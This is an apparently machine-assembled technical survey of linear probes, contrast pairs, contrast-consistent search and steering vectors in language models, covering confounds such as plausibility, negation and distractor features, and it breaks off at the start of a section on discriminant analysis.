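# How far contrast pairs and linear probes isolate single features in language models

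## What a linear probe or a contrast pair is supposed to show

A language model turns text into long vectors of numbers, and much of the research on what models represent consists of looking for patterns in those vectors. Most of it uses two tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's vectors. A contrast pair is two texts that differ in that property and as little else as possible. Subtracting one text's vector from the other's gives a candidate for how the model represents the property. Both tools yield a direction in the space of these vectors. Papers tend to call it "the truth direction" or "the deception direction", which implies much more than that the classifier works.

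### Activations, probes and pairs

Almost all current language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector for each through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one position. The number of entries in the vector, d, depends on the model. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) lists 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's situation, that activations represent. The target feature is the one the researcher wants to find.

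For example, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with true and false combinations and ran the resulting statements through Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They recorded the residual stream over the punctuation that ends each statement, because swapping activations around that point between a true and a false prompt changed how strongly the model favoured "TRUE" over "FALSE". Each statement becomes a point x in d dimensions, labelled true or false.

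A linear probe fits a weight vector w and a number b to these points:

p(x) = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1, so p(x) serves as an estimated probability that the statement is true. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. The points where w·x + b = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat boundary perpendicular to w. Researchers report accuracy, which depends on a cut-off, or AUROC, which does not. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUROC of 0 means that the direction separates the classes perfectly but has the wrong sign.

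The contrast-pair route needs no training at all. "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" differ in one word, and the truth value changes with it. The difference between their activations is the pair's displacement. Averaging over N pairs gives

v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)],

where h(xᵢ⁺) and h(xᵢ⁻) are the activations for the true and the false member of pair i. An average of differences is a difference of averages, so v is also the difference of means, the direction from the average false activation to the average true one. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the same formula and then the usual next step: while the model runs, replace h with h + αv, for some strength α, and see how the output changes. This is steering. Random vectors of the same length serve there as a control, since any large enough push disturbs a model somewhat.

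Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers, placed at many points in a network without affecting it. In the network ResNet-50, probe error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest block. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained a linear classifier to separate pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from random pictures. They called the vector w perpendicular to its boundary a concept activation vector, and measured how far a small step along it raised the network's score for "zebra". Because a random set of images also yields a vector, they refitted each concept against many random sets, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts whose effect was consistent. By 2022 researchers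 were already altering the activations of language models to change their output. The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) needs only one pair of opposite prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and subtracts the activations for the second from those for the first. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs instead. Adding their corrigibility vector to Llama 2 13B Chat raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Their sycophancy vector had much less effect on the same kind of test, changing the score from 0.63 to 0.60 when added and to 0.56 when subtracted.

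### The linear representation hypothesis

The reason to expect a direction, and not some more complicated shape, is the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols,

z = Ac.

Here z is an activation, c lists the values of the features for the current input, and each column aᵢ of the matrix A is the direction for one feature. The model represents an input as a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present, so z = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₘaₘ. The number of features m can be far larger than d, the number of dimensions of z. Using the same equation in different notation, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features and read each one linearly to within a small error, provided no more than k are active at once.

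In the equation, subtracting the two members of a contrast pair gives A(c⁺ − c⁻), the sum of the directions of every feature that changed, each weighted by how much it changed. If only truth changed, the difference lies along the truth direction. Panickssery and colleagues argue that varying only the answer within a pair isolates the behaviour while "canceling out other confounding variables". Subtraction does cancel whatever the two members share, but it leaves in anything that changes together with the target. Swapping Chicago for Toronto changes the city, the truth value, and how often the city and the country occur together in ordinary text. Averaging over many pairs largely removes the effect of the particular cities, but the association between city and country remains because it is stronger in the true statement of nearly every pair.

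For a probe, the corresponding formula is w·z = c₁(w·a₁) + … + cₘ(w·aₘ). The probe's output responds to every feature whose direction has a non-zero dot product with w, so it measures truth alone only if that product is close to zero for every other feature that varies in the inputs. As Garg and colleagues stress, the best vector for reading a feature may therefore differ from the vector along which the model writes it.

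Researchers dispute how much of this holds in real models, partly because the hypothesis has two forms. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), following earlier work by Smith, distinguishes a strong form, in which all features that networks use are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle, count against the strong form. The weak form is unfalsifiable, since anyone can answer a counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of the "some". Neither form helps much in interpreting a particular probe, because the strong form is false and the weak form doesn't settle whether truth, for example, is a direction at layer 15 of a given model.

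Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. One of their cases shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a small GPT on records of the board game Othello, then probed it for the colour of the piece on each square. Probes for black against white reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looks like evidence of a non-linear code. But probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly, using a distinction nobody had tried at first.

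### Three claims behind one score

If a probe classifies city statements as true or false almost perfectly, its score is direct evidence only that truth is decodable from the activations, and the strength of that evidence depends on which score is reported. Readers commonly also conclude that w isolates truth as a single feature and that the model uses this direction when it produces its answers.

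Accuracy on the training data means next to nothing when d is large. If d + 1 points are in general position, meaning here that no single hyperplane contains them all, then a hyperplane can separate them however they are labelled +1 or −1. A separating hyperplane exists if some w and b satisfy w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every point xᵢ with label yᵢ. These are d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns (the d entries of w, plus b), and general position makes them independent, so they have a solution for every possible labelling. In Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096, so this holds for any 4,097 such points. Marks and Tegmark's set of negated Spanish translations has only 354 statements, so a probe in 4,096 dimensions could fit labels from coin flips without error. When Saglam and colleagues tested whether abstracts from different sciences form separable clusters, they dropped economics and quantitative finance,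 which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each, because sets smaller than the number of dimensions are "trivially linearly separable".

Testing on held-out data guards against mistaking memorisation for decodability. A probe that has memorised labels assigned by coin flip scores about 50% on new statements, so a high score on new statements establishes that the label is decodable from these activations, for inputs of this kind. But a label can be decodable without the network having learned anything, because the input and a large enough set of random transformations can be sufficient. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it was trained, and its random layers still reduced the test error from 8% to 2%. One common correction is selectivity, which Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language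 Modeling Loss*, define as the probe's held-out score minus the score of a second probe fitted to labels randomly assigned to word types. The subtraction removes what a probe can gain by memorising words.

More held-out data of the same kind cannot show that a probe isolates a single feature. Among the city statements, truth correlates at r = 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. A probe that measured only plausibility would therefore do well on both the training and held-out cities, because the random split preserves the correlation in both sets. Only data in which truth and plausibility diverge can distinguish the two. For the negated statement "The city of Paris is not in …", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false, and across the negated statements the correlation is −0.63. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text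 that was merely likely or unlikely, with no facts in it. These probes were accurate on Spanish translations, where probability and truth correlate at 0.95, and fell below chance on sets where the correlation is negative. So a probe can be highly accurate on one dataset without tracking truth at all. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) also cautions that a classifier can separate the values of a concept even where no consistent direction leads from one value to the other.

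Lee and colleagues distinguish how a representation forms, the path from input to activation, from how the model uses it, the path from activation to output. A probe tests only the first path, so finding out whether the model uses a direction requires changing the activation and measuring the effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark did this in LLaMA-2-13B, with a score where 0 meant no effect and 1 meant that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The logistic probe's direction, fitted on statements about cities, scored 0.13. The difference-of-means direction from the same data scored 0.77, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well.

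A successful intervention does not show that a direction isolates a single feature. A difference-of-means direction computed from the likely-or-unlikely text scored 0.70 under intervention, even though it classified truth poorly overall. Use and isolation therefore need separate tests. Testing use also requires access to the running model, while testing decodability requires only stored activations and labels.

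### Which claim a study needs

Not every application needs all three. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. The best probes, which are no longer strictly linear, performed comparably to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro as prompted classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, since the model computes its activations anyway. A filter like this needs little beyond decodability on the traffic it receives, and it hardly matters whether w is "the" direction for cyber misuse. Making decodability hold on real traffic was the hard part, because existing probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

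Research uses require more. Wang and colleagues fitted probes to 19 checkpoints from the training of two Pythia models to find when each of 12 linguistic properties becomes decodable, and they warn that decodability does not show that the model relies on the property. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, looked in the residual stream for signs that a model had been trained on a benchmark's questions. He starts from the premise that a probe fitted to tell two sets of questions apart will use any difference between them, including topic and style. A lie detector that has to work on a model's future lies has the same problem. If its direction tracks implausible text, it will fail on plausible lies, which are the ones that matter.

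A direction can score highly without isolating a feature for three reasons. Some other property may vary with the label in the data, as plausibility does among the cities. The fitting method may choose a poor direction from good data, as the gap between 0.13 and 0.77 suggests. Or the model may not represent the target as a single direction, in which case any one w is an approximation. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found steering less reliable for behaviours whose displacements differ in direction from pair to pair. These errors can be hard to tell apart. In a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the axis separating true from false city statements was nearly perpendicular to the axis separating true from false negations of those statements. This would happen if the axes mixed truth with city–country association,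 or if the model had no common representation of truth for the two kinds of sentence at that depth.

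## Building contrast pairs, and what else changes with the target

Making a true sentence false requires changing at least one word, and the new word may also change the sentence's topic, tone, length or probability. Collecting more pairs removes some of these side changes from the average displacement but not others.

### What averaging removes

Write Δᵢₖ for the change in feature k from the false to the true member of pair i. Under the linear equation z = Ac, the pair's displacement is

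δᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻) = Δᵢ₁a₁ + Δᵢ₂a₂ + … + Δᵢₘaₘ.

Averaging over N pairs gives aₖ a weight equal to the mean change in feature k, so a side feature cancels out of the difference of means only if its changes average to zero.

Suppose a side feature increases by s in a fraction q of the pairs and decreases by s in the rest. Its mean change is (2q − 1)s, and the estimate from N pairs has a standard error of 2s√(q(1 − q)/N). Adding pairs shrinks the standard error but doesn't change the mean, which is zero only when q is one half.

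For example, suppose the target shifts the activation by 1 along one axis, and a side feature shifts it by 3 along a perpendicular axis. If the side change has the same sign in 90% of pairs, its mean is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4. The mean displacement is then (1, 2.4), which has length 2.6. Its cosine with the target axis is 1/2.6 = 0.38, an angle of 67 degrees. The estimated side component would be 2.4 ± 0.18 with a hundred pairs and 2.4 ± 0.018 with ten thousand, so adding pairs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its direction. If the two signs are equally common, the mean displacement is (1, 0), which lies along the target axis.

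Even with balanced signs, some methods can miss the target. Some use the top principal component of the displacements, the direction along which their mean squared length is greatest. Without centring, the mean squared length is 1² = 1 along the target axis and 3² = 9 along the side axis, whatever the signs, so at 50% the top component is the side feature alone. Subtracting the mean displacement first would remove the target entirely, because the target changes by exactly 1 in every pair.

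| Pairs in which the side change has the same sign | Mean displacement | Cosine of the mean with the target | Cosine of the top component with the target | Mean squared length along the two components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 and 1.00 |
| 90% | (1, 2.4) | 0.38 | 0.27 | 9.66 and 0.34 |
| 100% | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 10.00 and 0.00 |

Something similar happens in Llama-2-7b. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, took pairs of city statements and read the layer 16 activations at the closing full stop. The top principal component of the differences classified the statements with 51% accuracy, about chance, while the second reached 97%.

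The number of pairs matters for side changes of random sign because real activations contain many of them. If K perpendicular side features of size 3 change with random sign, their combined average over N pairs has a length of about 3√(K/N). With 100 such features and 100 pairs, that is three times the length of the target's displacement.

### What a small edit changes

Most pairs in the literature come from one of a few kinds of edit, and each changes something besides the target.

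| Edit | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer word | "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes" or "No" | The last token; how likely the text is |
| Swapped name | Toronto or Chicago "is in Canada" | The city; how often city and country occur together |
| Inserted "not" | "Grass is green" or "Grass is not green" | Polarity (whether the sentence affirms or denies); length |
| Alternative outcome | The dinner guests "were gracious" or "went hungry" | Sentiment |
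| Rewritten claim | "Women are too emotional to lead" or "Women are effective leaders in many fields" | Most of the wording; tone; length |

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) adds syntax, lexical overlap, answer format and task framing to the list, and treats building the contrast as a central problem of steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) cautions that implicit imbalances can remain even after the data is balanced on known confounds. Its method compares the target class with the average of all the classes in the dataset, rather than with one neutral class, and then suppresses the variation that the target shares with the others.

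The edited token matters most when researchers read activations at that token. The vector at the end of "Are cats mammals? Yes" encodes the word "Yes", which perfectly separates the two halves of a dataset of such pairs.

Inserting "not" into a statement changes its meaning but also adds a token. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested these effects separately in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They took derogatory statements about groups of people, negated each with "not", and made a third version with the meaningless string "ttt" in place of "not". A probe that responds only to the extra token should treat "not" and "ttt" alike. Across 16 models, the substitution lowered scores for the models that had separated harmful from safe statements well, and left the other scores about the same. This is some evidence that the better models' scores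 depended on negation, although "ttt" also makes the sentence ungrammatical and improbable, which could lower a score by itself.

The same study shows how easily a pair can fail to be minimal. One of its examples sets "Feminists advocate equality" against "Feminists are not interested in equality, they hate men". The second sentence is three times as long as the first and also accuses feminists of hating men. A direction fitted to pairs like this could reflect length, hostility or the number of claims.

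Likelihood is harder to separate from truth than any of these, because people mostly write true things about cities and cats. In nearly every pair of Marks and Tegmark's city statements, the true statement is also the more likely one, which corresponds to the 90% row of the first table or worse.

### Contrast-consistent search

The difference of means requires someone to label which member of each pair is true. But labels record what people believe, and a model may come to represent facts that people don't know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces labels with the logical rule that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to the same question.

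For each question, x⁺ is the text with "Yes" appended and x⁻ the text with "No". CCS fits a linear probe p to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies this, so CCS adds a confidence term that is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. CCS needs both terms, because a probe that outputs 0 for everything minimises the confidence term. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and compares the result with 0.5. Neither term determines which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test set and reported the better one, so a reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

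Before fitting, they subtract the mean activation of the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Let u be the effect of the answer word and t the effect of truth. The difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions of question i is u + yᵢt, where yᵢ is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is. When both answers are correct equally often, the yᵢt terms average to zero, so the mean difference is u. Subtracting the two means therefore removes u and leaves yᵢt, along with any other feature whose change between the two versions flips sign from question to question.

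CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with their answers calibrated so that each option came up equally often, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Probes also transferred between tasks. One fitted to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, which suggests that CCS doesn't only pick up quirks of a particular dataset.

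But the consistency rule seems to contribute little. Burns and colleagues also tried taking the top principal component of the normalised differences, which doesn't use the fact that probabilities add up to 1, and this scored 70.1%. Most of the performance must come from the pairs and from the fact that truth happens to account for a large share of their differences.

### Consistency does not single out truth

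Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS objective is compatible with any way of dividing the questions in two. Let h(q) be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether it contains the letter z. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The consistency term is then

[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0.

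The confidence term, min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}², is also zero because one of the two numbers is always 0. So the probe has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged prediction is h(q).

Their second theorem starts with a probe, possibly imperfect, and any classification g of the questions. Replacing p with 1 − p for both members of the pair, on every question where the probe's prediction differs from g, produces a new probe that predicts g and has exactly the same loss. The consistency term stays the same because the replacement only reverses the sign of a quantity that is then squared. The confidence term also stays the same, provided it is corrected to treat outputs near 1 like outputs near 0.

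These theorems concern functions in general. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not show that a linear probe can express every such function, or that training would find it. They ran experiments to see what happens in practice, using the language models Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, and repeated each fit with 50 random seeds.

In the simplest experiment, each pair consisted of a film review followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. Both members of each pair then had a word added, "Banana" for half the pairs and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of every unsupervised method on the sentiment of the reviews fell to 50%. The top principal component and k-means clustering separated banana from shed instead. The CCS results varied with the random seed, and a substantial number of its probes classified banana against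 shed with 100% accuracy. The seed changes only the probe's starting weights, so the feature CCS finds can depend on chance.

The result is surprising given the displacement algebra, because it shows that a property held constant within each pair does not always cancel. "Banana" appears in both members of a pair, so if its effect were simply added to the activation, subtraction would remove it. But the top principal component of the differences separates "Banana" from "Shed", so the last word must change how the model represents "positive" as against "negative". This is an interaction, a part of the representation that depends on a combination of two features and is not the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, a linear probe can produce the output the theorem describes, 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", only if the activations have a direction for this exclusive-or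 of the two words.

Real data doesn't come with "Shed" appended, so Farquhar and colleagues moved to more natural distractors. In one version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative. All the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and CCS did so without the earlier split between seeds. In another version, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't state her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer on texts about companies, while on other topics they were mostly right. The other methods stayed accurate, although a plot of the activations still showed separate clusters for company and non-company texts.

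The activations in these experiments still contained information about sentiment. In the plots for both the banana and Alice prompts, the large clusters for the distractor contain smaller ones for the review. Logistic regression with labels also did well throughout, but its reported accuracy is on training data, so it is weak evidence.

The Alice results have two limits. With the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL, the methods picked up her opinion only after it was repeated several times, and the model was resistant to the company version. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the probes may represent whether Alice's word and the final word match ("positive" twice or "negative" twice) rather than her opinion, since both features would give identical results. That reading does little to defend CCS as a way to find knowledge, because a match between two words is even further from knowledge than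 somebody's opinion is.

Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so a researcher could find the right one among them. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that predicting internet text rewards a model for representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each set of beliefs is about as consistent as knowledge. An additional consistency requirement would exclude a banana feature but probably not features that represent these beliefs.

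Later work supports this. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adding a sycophancy cue to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, a punctuation cue lowered it by no more than 5 points and a grammatical tense cue by no more than 2. The proposed explanation is that sycophancy is more salient in the model than tense. On a set of online comments, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness or better, even when the prompt asked for sexual explicitness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a target that is not salient at all. Its unsupervised method had to guess which of two poems a reader preferred. The reader secretly preferred poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better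 than chance.

### How many features a dataset contrasts

Schouten and Bloem found that CCS follows prominent features because of its confidence term. This term is meant to exclude the probe that outputs 0.5 for every input. Schouten and Bloem instead excluded that probe by fixing the length of w at 1 and discarding directions in which the training data do not vary, then fitted with the consistency term alone. Accuracy on the city statements was 67%, compared with 99% for full CCS and 98% for the confidence term alone.

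A probability close to 0 or 1 requires w·x to be far from zero. When w has a fixed length, this happens only along directions in which the activations vary widely, so the confidence term pushes w towards the directions of highest variance. On film reviews, probes fitted with the confidence term alone had an average cosine above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations, while probes fitted with the consistency term alone were nearly orthogonal to the first few components.

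The pull towards high variance does some good. Along a direction in which hardly anything varies, every w·x is near zero and every probability near 0.5, so the probabilities in each pair add up to 1 without this meaning anything. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the two members should cancel closely relative to how much the activations vary along the same direction. They turn this into an eigenvalue problem. Let X⁺ and X⁻ be the matrices whose rows are the centred activations of the two halves. Subtracting the variation of the activations from the variation of the displacements leaves

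M = −(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺).

For a direction e of length 1, the corresponding score is

eᵀMe = −2 Σ (e·xᵢ⁺)(e·xᵢ⁻).

A pair raises the score if its members fall on opposite sides of zero along e, and lowers it if they fall on the same side, as they do for content they share. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is its score. The method has no random starting point, so it always gives the same answer. For the city statements read at the full stop, the first eigenvector classifies with 99% accuracy, whereas the top principal component of the differences was at chance. Schouten and Bloem think the principal component had probably found a direction with high overall variance, and the same-side penalty in M counts against such directions.

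The eigenvalues also give a rough idea of how many features a dataset contrasts. If the pairs isolate one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it is for Amazon reviews. For SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the eigenvalues fall off gradually, and the accuracy of CCS on the answer token ranged from 49% to 87% or more depending on the seed. Across the nine datasets, CCS was unreliable on those whose eigenvalues fell off more gradually.

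COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, is the most instructive of the nine. Each item describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. For "The bar closed", the choices are that it was crowded and that it was 3 AM. With activations from the answer token, the first eigenvector reached 53% accuracy and CCS between 51% and 68%, and two eigenvalues stood out instead of one. So Schouten and Bloem read the items with the largest values on the first eigenvector. When a host served dinner, the guests going hungry scored 3.2 and the guests being gracious scored −2.3. When a scientist conducted an experiment, fabricating the data scored 3.9 and validating the theory scored −2.9. Items near zero tended to have two emotionally neutral choices, such as a car accelerating or its door opening. The first eigenvector appears to represent sentiment, which happened to differ between the choices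 in many items. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run.

The sentiment interpretation rests on reading examples, not on measured accuracy, and identifying the second eigenvector as the useful one required labels. A single large eigenvalue is also weaker evidence of isolation than it looks. In the last row of the first table, the side feature changes with the target in every pair, and all of the squared length lies along one component. This is the most concentrated spectrum of the three, yet the direction has a cosine of 0.32 with the target. A flat spectrum reveals side features that change in only some pairs, but a side feature that always changes with the target merges with it into a single direction.

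### Truth and polarity

The same method can be used deliberately to separate several features. Schouten and Bloem wrote each city statement in four versions by varying the country and the presence of "not". The two true versions affirm the correct country or deny an incorrect one. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the claim was true without the "not", and the third by whether they contained "not" (their polarity). Truth and polarity thus occupy three perpendicular directions in this layer of Llama-2-7b, consistent with what Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024.

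The four versions make six possible pairs, none of which changes truth alone. Changing the country changes the truth and the underlying claim. Inserting "not" changes the truth and the polarity. Doing both changes the claim and the polarity but not the truth. A dataset whose pairs only swap countries in affirmative sentences cannot distinguish the truth of the sentence from the truth of the underlying claim, however many cities it contains, because an affirmative sentence is true exactly when its underlying claim is true.

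A negated sentence is true when its underlying claim is false. If t is the direction for truth and b the direction for the underlying claim, the mean displacement is along t + b for affirmative pairs and t − b for negated pairs. When t and b are perpendicular, the dot product of these displacements is |t|² − |b|², so the displacements are nearly perpendicular if t and b also have similar lengths. This may be why Marks and Tegmark found nearly perpendicular axes for affirmative and negated city statements, though their result came from a middle layer of the larger 13B model. Adding t + b and t − b gives 2t, so pooling equal numbers of both kinds of pair isolates truth, which neither kind does alone. Similarly, in pairs made by inserting "not", the true member is the affirmative one when the underlying claim is true and the negated one when it is false, so polarity cancels if half of the claims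 are false.

### Pairs that differ in several concepts

In the city example, whoever built the pairs knew which properties to vary. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) asked when it is possible to recover separate directions from pairs that differ in several unknown ways. One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The description, colour and texture change, but the shape and object do not.

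Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoder takes the difference between two activations, encodes it as a list of concept changes, and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of directions. Training minimises reconstruction error while limiting the average number of concept changes used. They prove that, under four assumptions and with the right limit, the best solution recovers the true directions. It doesn't identify which concept each direction represents or the direction's correct length, so someone still has to name the concepts by looking at what the directions do.

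The first assumption is linearity, z = Ac. If the model represents the concepts in any other way, the guarantee does not hold. The second is that the directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the activation has dimensions. Concepts that never change within a pair don't count toward this total, because they cancel in the subtraction. The third is that the changes in the data cover every dimension of the space of concept changes. Without the limit on the number of changes, these three assumptions determine the directions only up to an arbitrary linear mixture.

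The fourth assumption is that, for every concept, the pairs that leave it fixed include, between them, changes in all the others. This allows concepts to be correlated, and it allows every pair to change all concepts but one. Two concepts that always change together violate the assumption, and no amount of data can then separate them. For example, if each pair changes both the description and the colour or neither, replacing their two directions with a pair of mixtures rebuilds the differences equally well and generally uses the same number of changes, so the training objective does not favour the true directions. If the two also change in fixed proportion, like the (1, 3) in the last row of the first table, the data contain only a single direction for them, and the third assumption fails too.

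With one target and one side feature, the condition requires some pairs in which only the target changes and some in which only the side feature changes. The second kind is easy to forget because it is useless for computing a difference of means. With three properties the condition is looser, and the six pairs of city statements satisfy it even though none of them changes truth alone. But the fourth assumption also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously. A truth value that always flips by the same amount does not meet this requirement, though Joshi and colleagues refer to a weaker, more technical condition that would also suffice.

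Tests of the sparse shift autoencoder used final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and a score that is 1 when the learned coordinates match the concept labels perfectly up to order and scale. On word pairs with two correlated concepts, only one of which changed at a time, the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.90 and a linear probe with access to the labels scored 0.77. GemmaScope, a collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders, which rebuild single activations instead of differences between them, scored 0.58. On longer, natural texts, the linear probe did better, scoring 1.00 for sycophancy and 0.90 for refusal, while the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.71 and 0.62.

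## Choosing how to fit the direction

Even with perfect pairs and a feature that the model represents as a single direction, a researcher can choose between two directions. A linear probe estimates the direction that best predicts the feature from the activations, and a difference of means estimates the direction in which the feature changes the activations. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call these the filter and the pattern. They wrote for neuroscientists, who often treated a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain performs a function, and warned that a surgeon relying on such a map could cut the wrong tissue.

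### A signal and a distractor

In their simplest example, two sensors record a brain:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d.

Here s is the signal of interest and d is a distractor, such as the heartbeat. Since x₁ − x₂ = s, the filter w = (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly. But s affects only the first sensor, so its pattern is (1, 0), at 45 degrees to the filter. The second sensor contains no signal, but its weight is equal in magnitude to the first sensor's because subtracting it cancels the distractor.

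In a language model, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d could be two entries of an activation, with s standing for truth and d for the length of the statement. Suppose someone steers with the probe's weights by adding (1, −1) to the activation. This raises s, which equals x₁ − x₂, by 2 and lowers d by 1, making the statement both "truer" and "shorter". Adding (1, 0) instead raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged. The probe is perfectly accurate, so checking its accuracy would not reveal that steering with its weights also changes d.

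The two directions differ even when the signal s and the distractor d are independent, because the patterns of s and d, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are not perpendicular. Schouten and Bloem describe the same geometry for contrast pairs. If the members of a pair share d but have opposite signals, s and −s, their difference is 2s(1, 0), which gives the signal's pattern. Their sum is 2d(1, 1), which lies on the boundary between the classes. The filter is perpendicular to that boundary, so its direction depends on the distractor's pattern.

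### Converting a filter into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues convert one into the other with the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

a = Σw / Var(w·x).

If s and d are independent and each has variance 1, then x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The rows of Σ are therefore (2, 1) and (1, 1), and

Σw = (2·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0).

The output w·x = s has variance 1, so a = (1, 0), which is the correct pattern. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the probe's output, so we can compute Σw without computing all of Σ. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* used the conversion to find which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions.

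Conversely, the filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹a. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the filter and a coincide only if the activations vary equally in all directions. That condition is necessary for them to coincide for every possible feature, but for a single feature, a only needs to be an eigenvector of Σ, as it would be if the distractor's pattern were (0, 1).

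Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that, for a feature with two values, the pattern is the difference of means. Anyone who has the labels can therefore skip the conversion, which is mainly useful for a finished probe whose training labels are missing.

### Discriminant analysis, logistic regression and ridge regression

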